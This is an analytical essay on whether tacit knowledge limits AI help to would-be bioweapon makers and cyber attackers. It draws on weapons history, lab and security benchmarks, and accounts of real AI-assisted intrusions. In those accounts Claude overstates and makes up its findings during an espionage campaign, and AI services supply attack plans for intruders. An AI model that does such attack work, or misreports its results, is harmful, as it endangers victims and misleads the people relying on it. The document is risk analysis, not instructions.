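The term "tacit knowledge" covers several kinds of know-how that are hard to write down, and written advice conveys some of them much better than others. People who doubt that a chatbot could help a beginner make a biological weapon often point to tacit knowledge. If laboratory work depends on it, an assistant that learned mostly from text may have little to offer once the practical work starts.

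Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an article for SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology test, take three types from earlier research. A bakery has all of them:

- **Weak tacit knowledge** is judgement that an expert could put into words but usually hasn't. A baker uses slightly less water on humid days, and nobody has ever asked her to write that down.
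- **Somatic tacit knowledge** is bodily skill, such as shaping a loaf so that it holds together. Reading about it helps a little, but the hands still have to learn it.
- **Communal tacit knowledge** belongs to a group. Five people who have worked the Saturday shift together for years know who will take the bread out when the phone rings. If two of them leave, the other three may not be able to explain how it all worked.

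Only weak tacit knowledge is clearly teachable through an assistant's written advice. The other kinds are a stronger barrier when an attacker needs more of them or when they take longer to learn.

### Soviet factories with full instructions

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, makes the fullest case that the barrier is strong in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015). She argues that developing these weapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves what the investment would suggest. In her account, using materials and documents is harder than getting them, because living organisms behave unpredictably and experts carry much of the relevant knowledge in their heads.

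Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* comes from two Soviet weapons, based on anthrax and smallpox. A Russian institute designed them and sent detailed protocols and samples to other facilities for production, but staff there could not produce either weapon until the designers came to help in person. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, it took five years to produce the anthrax weapon. The designers filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but adapting the process to the local plant and conditions took three more years of experiments. The final weapon differed from the original design.

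The staff at Stepnogorsk therefore spent three of the five years on adaptation, even though they had the documents and had worked alongside the people who wrote them. An assistant with all of the designers' knowledge might have saved much of the other two years. This is good evidence for the efficiency-based sceptic, because most of the delay came from problems that nobody already knew how to solve. However, the staff were trying to make a military weapon on an industrial scale, and a small group might need to do much less.

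In the Soviet case, it is also hard to separate missing know-how from bad management. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a set of reviews by Eden, Egert and colleagues of Ouagrham-Gormley's book, Lynn Eden summarises the book's findings on the Soviet programme. Rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy led staff to concentrate on "correct" procedures and even to fake results. Better advice would not have fixed these problems. Eden also notes, citing a newspaper report about a Soviet defector, that the programme still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria and scores of tons of smallpox and plague. If these figures are roughly right, the barrier delayed a rich and determined state but didn't stop it.

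Ouagrham-Gormley treats organisation as part of the same problem, because people pass on tacit knowledge by working closely together, and secrecy keeps them apart. Her 2012 article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that such factors constrained small programmes as much as large ones, and that they hamper covert programmes most. An attacker who works alone avoids the difficulty of coordinating a team but has no colleagues to learn from.

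### What did Aum Shinrikyo lack?

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that made sarin, is the main test of whether a private group could do better. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied the cult's weapons work with the help of insiders. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws heavily on that research, to which he contributed early on.

By 1995, the cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan, many properties, and millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The cult tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax and sprayed large amounts of the results in and around Tokyo, but apparently no one fell ill.

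Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous agent. Its anthrax, for instance, was a strain used in vaccines. Two members later said they had known this and had planned to make it lethal through genetic engineering, which Bleek considers almost certainly beyond them. He also thinks later problems would probably have defeated the cult even if it had solved this one.

Practical skill was part of what the programme lacked. Its head had trained on viruses and, in Bleek's view, lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, made the same point when he presented the study. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He added that with chemical weapons, someone with suitable training can follow the recipe.

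The biological programme was also badly organised. The leader's whims drove it, and when police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult took this as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. But the sarin programme had the same leader and the same need for secrecy, and it killed people. Bad organisation therefore can't fully explain the failure in biology, although the cult may simply have had better chemists than biologists.

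The cult's plainest failure was poor judgement. Before the first attacks, it tested its supposed toxin on mice, which showed no effects. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the liquid, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of illness afterwards. The cult still sprayed the liquid, although someone without years of laboratory experience could have seen that these results were discouraging.

This makes Aum a difficult case for both sides. The head of the programme had trained in an adjacent field, and stored expertise should help that kind of user most. An assistant might have supplied what a virus specialist didn't know about bacteria, but it could not have made the cult pay attention to its own evidence.

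In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) took the failure of Aum, a well-funded and motivated group, as evidence that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many had claimed. The inference is reasonable, but one very unusual cult is weak evidence for it. Bleek blames Aum's bungling as much as the inherent difficulty of the work, and warns that a later group might be more competent.

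The small number of state programmes is an even weaker measure of difficulty, because a government may see no use for such weapons. Cross and Carus (2025) consider military utility and bureaucracy as well as technology when they ask what leads states to adopt these weapons.

### Weeks for the basics, years for judgement

Jia and colleagues object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They arrange laboratory skills by how long a person takes to learn them. The last column of the table adds a distinction they do not use, between crystallized expertise and fluid intelligence.

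| Skill | Time to learn, as SecureBio estimates it | Crystallized or fluid? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without | Crystallized, but in the hands |
| Running a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Crystallized |
| Recognising common failures with documented fixes | Weeks to months | Crystallized |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment or conditions | Months to years | Mixed |
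| Diagnosing failures that no documentation covers | Years | Fluid, with a lot of stored experience |

The estimate for the last skill suggests that even expert judgement relies partly on stored knowledge. If diagnosing a new failure took only reasoning, a very bright student could do it in her first week. Learning to do it probably takes years because experts compare each new failure with the many they have already seen.

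Recent results on the virology test fit this account. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% without human help, about as well as teams of leading virologists. So models now have a great deal of weak tacit knowledge about troubleshooting. But the test can only include problems whose answers virologists could agree on, so it can't cover faults that nobody has met before.

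Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can acquire the basic skills. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Some 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Jia and colleagues also argue that training materials are easy to find and that many procedures tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

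These examples show that many people can learn laboratory work, but not how quickly someone can learn it alone. A degree takes years, and students usually have teachers, equipment and classmates. Active Site's trial is a better test. Most of its novices learned to grow cells, but very few completed the core sequence.

Competence at each technique also doesn't guarantee success at a long procedure. If a novice gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and every step has to go right, she will complete the procedure only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). How much this matters depends on whether the procedure tolerates mistakes and whether she can start again.

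SecureBio works to reduce biological risks, so it has some reason to emphasise how easily someone could cause harm. Its time estimates rest largely on its scientists' combined experience of about 60 years in the laboratory. They know the work well, but people who became scientists are not a random sample of those who try, and they may have forgotten how much a supervisor helped. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera puts much more weight on that help. She argues that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire through hands-on mentorship.

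SecureBio and Ouagrham-Gormley disagree less about learning times than they appear to, since the three years of adaptation at Stepnogorsk are consistent with SecureBio's "months to years". The main dispute is over what an attacker needs. Jia and colleagues claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. Ouagrham-Gormley answers such claims by arguing that a biological agent isn't yet a weapon, and that each later stage of development requires different skills and can ruin the results of earlier stages. The historical programmes can't settle this dispute because they mostly attempted something more ambitious than the simplest route.

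Even if SecureBio is right, a barrier that takes weeks or months to cross still matters, since Righetti expects most attackers to give up within a few months. An assistant that shortened the learning period could therefore help attackers, but only if it can teach hands-on skills.

### Putting an expert's know-how into words

Experts are often poor at explaining what they do, so a model might learn more by watching them than by asking them. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with online mathematics tutoring for children. They gave 320 short conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each conversation ended in a pupil's mistake and came with two replies, one by a novice tutor and one by an expert. They then asked GPT-4o to write down the steps in the experts' thinking.

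The researchers randomly assigned people with no experience of tutoring mathematics to different kinds of guidance, and 456 remained in the analysis. One group received GPT-4o's steps, and another received a fixed-format version of those steps. The other groups received a framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors, steps that GPT-4o had written without seeing any conversations, or no guidance. Each person replied to five mistakes, and the replies received scores from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring.

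| Guidance | Average gap behind experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, without conversations | 0.48 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, from conversations | −0.09 |

Novices given the steps drawn from real conversations scored about as well as the experts, and roughly half a point higher than novices given the experts' own framework. This is decent evidence that a model can use a record of experts' behaviour to find know-how that they hadn't managed to express clearly.

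However, this know-how was fairly easy to acquire. The advantage over the experts' framework came almost entirely from caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's list included instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort and finish with encouragement, while the experts' framework mentioned encouragement only as one option among many. Most adults can be encouraging when reminded, but a reminder won't give them manual dexterity.

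GPT-4o also scored the replies in the main analysis, and it might have given higher scores to replies that followed its own advice. Cho and colleagues compared its scores with those of human tutors and repeated their analysis with other models. These checks make such bias less likely but don't rule it out.

Like laboratory work, online tutoring requires a person to notice what has gone wrong and choose a response. But the tutor works entirely in text, so the transcript records everything she does. A laboratory notebook leaves out how a scientist held a tube and what she noticed before she decided to start again. The tutoring experiment is therefore about weak tacit knowledge and provides almost no evidence about somatic skill.

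The results also depended on having conversations that showed experts at work. Without them, GPT-4o's advice was no better than the experts' own. Plenty of videos show routine laboratory techniques, but past weapons programmes worked in secret, and much of what their staff learned probably survives only in their memories. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such knowledge fades when people stop practising it or a team breaks up.

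### Letting a robot do the handling

Another way around hands-on skill is to have a machine do the work. Liquid-handling robots can measure and move small amounts of liquid, but someone has to program them. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from SecureBio and Active Site, includes a task in which AI systems write a program to make such a robot join pieces of DNA. In simulation, biologists with programming experience averaged 20% on this task, while two recent models scored 100% in all ten of their attempts.

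The researchers then tried it in a real laboratory with an older model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A human assistant showed the model photographs of the robot, told it where the materials were, and passed on any error messages. The assistant did not correct the programs, and all three runs succeeded.

Most of Active Site's novices failed at this general kind of task, but the robot test was easier in that the pieces of DNA came in a commercial kit, whereas many of the novices had chosen the wrong pieces. Three successes in three attempts are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 30%. Still, the experiment shows that a model can sometimes use stored knowledge of published methods and programming to replace a person's manual skill at a routine step.

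Liu and colleagues found that models did best on tasks with well-documented methods and worst on a task with no published method. One would expect this of an assistant that lacks fluid intelligence, but the models still outscored the median expert on every task.

Robots can do more lab work than handling liquids. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes BioMARS, a system that combines language models with a two-armed robot. It grew cells about as successfully as people do by hand and could detect some errors in its own procedure. Chan and colleagues still conclude that AI currently helps mainly with digital tasks, and that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers.

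To automate the work, someone also has to get a robot, set it up, load it with the right materials and notice if the product is wrong. A novice with a robot needs less dexterity but more money and access, which many lone attackers lack.

### Which know-how can an assistant supply?

A non-fluid assistant can supply much of the weak tacit knowledge that somebody has recorded, even if no single textbook contains it. This includes the order of steps, the signs of common failures and the usual fixes. But the user has to recognise when the advice is wrong, and Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people without basic training in the field can't. More accurate models would reduce this problem, though even perfect instructions may need adjusting to a particular laboratory.

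An AI model cannot directly give someone hands-on skill, but it can make practice more efficient by telling a learner what to watch for or commenting on a photograph of the result. The learner still needs days or weeks of practice, unless a machine does the step instead.

Communal knowledge comes partly from having several specialists in the same place, and an AI assistant can replace some of the missing ones. A virologist working alone could ask it about bacteria or engineering. It is much less able to replace a team's shared habits, or the colleagues who would have convinced Aum's leaders that their tests had failed.

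The same advice may help a group more than an individual. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn information into practical capability. On this view, the most worrying user of a non-fluid assistant would be a small team with practical training and a few gaps in its knowledge. None of the trials with novices has tested such a team.

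## How far does stored skill go in a cyber attack?

Manual skill hardly matters in most cyber attacks, because the attacker works at a keyboard and the target is software. In biology, even an excellent adviser needs someone to do the laboratory work, but an AI system with access to a computer can write the code, run it, read the result and continue by itself.

Failed attempts also waste much less time in a cyber attack than in lab work. Active Site's novices could wait a day to find out whether their pieces of DNA had joined correctly. Someone who tests an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw, on her own copy of a program often knows within seconds whether it works, and she can try again with almost no effort. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries differ enough to be independent, a hundred tries give an 87% chance of at least one success.

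The sceptical argument based on learning efficiency is weaker when an attacker can practise in private. By Chollet's definition, a system is less intelligent if it needs more experience to learn a skill, but failed attempts in private take only time and some money for computing. An attacker can practise this way on a popular open-source program, which anyone can download, but not on a bank's internal network, where a failed attempt may alert someone.

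### How intruders get in

The reply's first premise is that people can do serious harm by known methods. This is easier to check in cyber than in biology because investigators record thousands of break-ins every year. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the US telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out during 2025. Mandiant's head, Kutscher (2026), gives further figures in *M-Trends 2026*.

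The table shows how the intruders first got in. Verizon's percentages leave out accidents and insiders who misused their access, and the two companies define their categories a little differently.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing (fraudulent messages) | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Deception in conversation, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
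| Misuse of login details | 13% | Not given |
| Access left over from an earlier break-in | Not given | 10% |

About 35% of the breaches in Verizon's data began with deception or misused logins, neither of which requires discovering anything new about software. Attackers misused login details at some stage in 39% of breaches, often after getting in another way. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant found 23% of intrusions into cloud services began with voice phishing and only 6% with exploits.

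The exploited flaws are harder to classify because Verizon doesn't divide its 31% into flaws that already had a fix and zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them. It does analyse the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Researchers detected attacks on 991 of these flaws over a year. Nearly half of the 991 were attacked almost every day, and 80% of that group had been on public record before 2024. Old flaws remain useful to attackers because organisations are slow to fix them. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws found on their systems. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise in exploitation, from 20% to 31% of breaches in a year, to slow fixing rather than AI, because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

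However, a catalogue of known flaws can't show how often attackers use unknown ones, and Mandiant's evidence suggests they do so fairly often. Kutscher reports that the average time from the release of a fix to the first exploitation fell to an estimated minus seven days, and concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a fix exists. But the average could be negative even if most of the flaws already had a fix. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth 160 days before it, the average would also be minus seven days. Mandiant also investigates a good deal of espionage, where zero-days are more common than in ordinary crime.

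These figures don't give an exact share for known methods, but it is probably well over half. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and organisational failures. Even attackers who use AI mostly ask for help with familiar techniques. Verizon examined misuse of Anthropic's Claude and found that under 2.5% of the techniques it observed were rare. The main weakness of breach statistics as evidence for the first premise is that they count every break-in once, whether it exposes a mailing list or shuts down a hospital. They are much better evidence about how intruders usually get in than about the rare attacks that do the most damage.

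### A 32-step attack with nobody defending

Breaking into a network is only the beginning of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far models can get on their own on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps. Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10.

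Opus 4.6 provides the best evidence for the reply. It scored only 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games, yet it got halfway, on average, through a long attack. It did much better on ARC-AGI-2, so it's an imperfect example of an assistant that lacks fluid intelligence. Half an attack may be useless to someone who wants data from the far end of the network. But the institute tested the models without human help, and a competent partner might have helped Opus 4.6 complete the attack by getting it past the steps where it got stuck.

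Small gains in reliability at each step make a large difference over 32 steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. It is uncertain whether the later Mythos version was more reliable. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in favour of the later one would occur by chance in about 18% of such comparisons.

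The range has no active defenders. Nobody investigates alarms, changes passwords or disconnects machines, so a model can make any amount of noise without consequence. The only surprises are the ones the designers built in, which limits how well the results can test the sceptic's inference. The results are good evidence that models can carry out a long series of procedures, but much weaker evidence that they could beat a company whose staff are watching.

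Later models have gone further. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on the institute's hardest range, although that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. These successes aren't evidence about stored skill in particular, because GPT-6 Astra had already shown that this family of models handles unfamiliar games well.

### Is a new flaw an unfamiliar problem?

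A zero-day is a flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it, but it's often a familiar mistake in a new place, so finding it may not require fluid intelligence. Similarly, a proofreader can find a misspelling in a manuscript no one else has read without learning anything new about spelling.

Programmers do repeat their mistakes. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, used a standard list of software weaknesses to sort 209 publicly disclosed flaws in how programs handle memory. Three types made up 163 of them, or 78%: reading past the end of a block of memory, writing past the end of one, and using a block after the program has released it. The sample includes only memory flaws, which are less varied than software flaws in general, and an AI model did the sorting. Still, someone who knows these three patterns well has a good idea what to look for in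 unfamiliar code.

Spotting a familiar kind of flaw in new code therefore counts as crystallized expertise. That would explain how Opus 4.6 found hundreds of previously unknown flaws, by Anthropic's count, yet did so badly on ARC-AGI-3.

Other flaws have less precedent. They may arise from the unusual logic of one application, or from mathematics that only one system uses. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) examined where AI systems begin to fail in these competitions, in which players attack deliberately flawed software to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. It found that over the 2025–26 season, AI systems reliably solved easy and intermediate problems in three categories, including cryptography and attacks on websites. The website problems they failed to solve had no published precedent, and these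 became easier for the models once somebody published a solution. In cryptography, the models failed when a problem required original mathematics.

One would expect this of systems that apply stored patterns, but the evidence is fairly informal. It comes from published benchmarks, public discussions, three interviews and the researchers' own experience as competitors. In one of their examples, the obstacles for AI also seem to have been size, physical handling and human contact rather than new ideas. At the Insomni'hack competition, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the three the AI didn't solve, one came as a file of about eight gigabytes that the organisers had to hand out physically, one was a video game on a real console, and one required players to deceive the organisers in person. The season also ended before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the limit of what AI can solve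 has probably moved.

Macaulay and colleagues credit much of the improvement to software that lets a model run tools, read the error messages and revise its attempt. With this immediate feedback, a model can recover from a wrong first guess. A model that does so is adapting a little, even if it remembers nothing afterwards, so it doesn't fit the sceptic's description of a system that stalls at the first surprise well.

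### Flaws without a published solution

Models may score well on security tests because they have memorized the answers. Most tests use flaws that became public years ago, so the training data may include their descriptions, exploits and fixes. If models succeed mainly by recalling particular solutions, they will be much less useful against software whose flaws nobody has described.

Heldt and colleagues tested models in five software environments for which no specific solution was public. Four involved flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately and nobody had yet fixed. They built the fifth by altering a communication protocol. In each task, AI systems had up to three hours to either exploit a flaw or repair it. Automatic checks, rather than an AI model, scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The table shows average scores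 for six of the seven systems.

| Model | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Four of these models, including the freely downloadable Kimi K3, earned more than half the available credit for attacks, so they can evidently make progress without a published solution. These scores can't be read as success rates, because a model can earn partial credit without producing a complete exploit.

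GPT-5.6 Sol's low score is puzzling because it scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. The public test may have overstated its ability, or the software around the model may have limited its performance here. Refusals could also explain the low score, but in a separate experiment the newer GPT-6 Sol averaged only 0.12 over 17 attacks, even though the researchers used it through OpenAI's special access programme for cyber work.

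For comparison, Heldt and colleagues gave three older systems the 209 disclosed memory flaws. The systems exploited between 161 and 201 of them, or 77% to 96%, whereas the average attack score across the five nonpublic environments was about 0.36. Recall of the disclosed flaws might explain the difference, but the researchers say they can't separate the effect of disclosure from other differences between the two sets of tasks. The tasks used different models and different scoring, the nonpublic flaws may have been harder, and the systems attacking the disclosed flaws received diagnostic information about how each program crashed. A cleaner test would give the same flaws to models trained before and after publication, and use a matched set of flaws that stayed private to account for general improvement in the models.

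Even that test would show only whether models need to have seen the answer, not whether they use fluid intelligence to solve the problem. Heldt and colleagues could assign a standard weakness type to 71 of the 82 versions of their nonpublic and cryptographic tasks, so most of the flaws were of a recognised kind, even where nobody had published a solution. A model that exploits one of them may be doing what the proofreader does. The results rule out simple recall as the whole explanation, but they are compatible with stored skill.

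The cryptographic tasks suggest a limit to that skill. On attacks against one common class of weak cryptography, six systems averaged 0.00 in one environment and 0.06 in another, although they did better at repairing the same weakness. Macaulay and colleagues similarly observed that AI systems still fail at harder cryptography. But some of these tasks required several attacks in sequence, so the low scores may have been due more to the length of the tasks than to unfamiliar mathematics.

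The researchers also ran repeated contests in which one AI system changed the software to defend it and another then attacked. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had altered the code. In one round they examined closely, the attacker read the repair and found a way around it, which is a real but modest example of adaptation. The 115 wins exaggerate how often this happened, because an attacker also won if the repair broke the program. The researchers checked only five rounds in detail. A separate count is more informative. After a defender had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test periods, or about 18%.

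Defenders were also bad at judging their own work. In 9 of the 12 cases in which an AI system claimed to have completely repaired a nonpublic flaw, external checks contradicted the claim. Attackers can check their work more easily, because an exploit has to work only once and its author can usually see whether it did, while a repair has to hold even against attacks its author hasn't thought of.

### What people add to the assistant

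Heldt and colleagues measured what AI systems do alone, not the uplift they give people. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied people using AI in a 24-hour capture-the-flag competition at a university. Of the 95 competitors, 41 took part in the study, most of them undergraduates. They could consult an assistant that ran on three Claude models and recorded every message. The organisers had written all 17 challenges for the event, so there were no published solutions to remember.

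Before the competition, most participants expected to work through the problems with the assistant by trial and error, but they mostly pasted in the whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. Many then did little more than run the commands it suggested and report the results, typically within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands.

People with little experience using AI for security wrote worse prompts, which often left out details the model needed. They succeeded in 27% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 62% for experienced users. The assistant's errors, which included refusals, were also more common in their conversations (42% against 17%), and nearly all of the refusals occurred there. Some of the weakest teams kept submitting the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, and this worked only 13% of the time. An expert who reviewed some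 of the conversations noticed that strong players told the model what they had observed and what they suspected, while weak players let it continue with a wrong idea for a long time.

Among participants who knew little about security, those who had used AI a lot did better. In that group, 64% reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with little AI experience solved at most one challenge. This comparison can't show that skill with chatbots can replace knowledge of security, because Tang and colleagues measured experience with AI by asking how many *security challenges* a person had already solved with it. Anyone with a high number had spent time on security problems and had probably learned something from them.

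One participant, who reported no experience in any of the competition's subjects, is a better example of what an assistant can do for a beginner. This person asked the assistant many questions and used the answers to give it better instructions, and as a result solved several challenges and earned the second-highest score among complete beginners. The participant later said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask, which may also have held people back in the biology planning trials.

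The study doesn't measure uplift either, because it had no group that worked without AI. Some of the experienced users might have done nearly as well with a search engine. A proper trial would randomly assign both beginners and trained people to work with or without an assistant on new challenges, as Active Site did in the laboratory. It would also need to test the same model alone, because the model did very well without a human in this competition.

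Tang and colleagues gave the same challenges to autonomous agents, AI systems that choose and carry out their own steps. The best agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models available to the participants. It scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points in about four hours for roughly $95, enough for second place among the human teams. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, which had up to three attempts at each challenge and could install whatever tools it needed, while the participants' assistant wasn't designed to solve challenges by itself. With the weaker Haiku 3.5 model, the same agent scored only 1,100 points, so its success depended heavily on what the model could already do.

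Many of the human teams would probably have scored higher if they had left the work to the agent. This counts against the third premise, that the human user supplies the adaptation, but it doesn't support the sceptic, because a user who needs to supply only the intent and $95 faces a lower barrier than one who must also supply the adaptation. People still did better than the agents at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. Those challenges required long sequences of work with several tools, and a person with some training could still contribute to them.

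## What have real attackers gained so far?

Unlike the students in the competition, real attackers have victims who may notice them, but they can also give up on a difficult victim and look for an easier one. Two accounts of real attacks that used AI are useful to compare because one describes a professional espionage group and the other a criminal with modest skills.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

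Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that independent agencies had not confirmed this attribution and that a Chinese embassy spokesperson called it "unfounded speculation".

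According to Anthropic, the group had ample resources and worked professionally. Its members chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude mapped the victims' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved each move to a riskier stage. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

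Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement, it says humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins and does not estimate the damage they caused.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. A false password fails as soon as someone tries it, but users who know what a real result looks like still have an advantage in checking.

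The model used in the campaign was older than Opus 4.6 and would probably have done no better on ARC-AGI-3. So the campaign is fairly good evidence that an assistant that lacks fluid intelligence can do much of the work in a real attack, at least when skilled people direct it.

### What does "80 to 90%" measure?

The percentage seems to leave out building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part.

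The share of the work AI did also doesn't measure uplift, because people might have done the same work without it. Klein thinks the campaign would have taken about ten people without AI. A state that employs plenty of hackers may have saved labour without gaining any ability it lacked.

Anthropic treats the pace of the campaign as proof that Claude was working mostly by itself. It first reported thousands of requests per second, but a day later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. That is still too fast for a person typing, so software was sending the requests, but the pace doesn't show how good the results were.

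Outside researchers were unimpressed. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler refuses to believe that attackers get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. The article also raises the possibility that the hackers would have broken into more of their targets by traditional methods. Even so, a lower success rate can be worthwhile if the attack needs fewer people. Suppose ten hackers working by hand could break into 10 of the 30 targets, and one hacker with Claude could break into five. The success rate would halve, but the number of break-ins per hacker would rise from one to five.

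Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knows which tasks AI accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. Anthropic reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools made for security testing. This supports the first premise, that known methods are enough to do harm, but it makes the AI's contribution harder to isolate.

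### A low-skilled attacker who moved on

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a much less capable attacker. The attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal or possibly a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. Companies use these devices to guard the entrance to their networks.

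AWS rates the attacker's technical ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools but struggled to write or repair them, and made up for this by using scripts, attack plans and step-by-step instructions from at least two commercial AI services. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service a full map of a victim's network and asked how to get further into it.

All 600 break-ins went through login pages that the devices' owners had left open to the internet and protected with weak passwords. None exploited a flaw in the devices. Once inside, the attacker stole the complete password databases of several organisations and targeted their backup systems, as criminals often do before they lock a victim's files and demand a ransom. AWS does not report any ransom demands.

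The attacker mostly failed against well-defended targets. When a company had fixed the flaw or closed the way in, the AI's instructions no longer applied and the attacker couldn't come up with an alternative. In notes on one victim, the attacker described the most important systems as "well-protected".

This is very close to what the efficiency-based sceptic predicts. Something unexpected disrupted the assistant's plan, the human attacker couldn't adapt it in the way the third premise requires, and the attack on that victim stalled. But the attacker had thousands of other devices to try and could move on to one where the plan worked. A large supply of similar victims can therefore partly replace the ability to adapt, though only for an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is.

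AWS doesn't name the AI services, so we can't tell how well they would have handled unfamiliar problems. It is also unclear how much of the campaign depended on them. Trying common passwords on exposed login pages is an old technique that needs little expertise. AI is more likely to have provided real uplift through the scripts that sorted hundreds of stolen files and the plans for what to do inside a network.

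### Four cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table summarises four of the report's hacking cases.

| Attacker | Ability before | What the AI did | What people did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Very high, if Anthropic has identified it correctly | Built phishing sites, ran commands inside victims' networks, rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Directed the intrusions and refined the automated routines | Stolen mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African state agency |
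| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | High, since the group already had a record of large data thefts | Searched for exposed passwords, explored networks, extracted data | Set the goals and demanded payment | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
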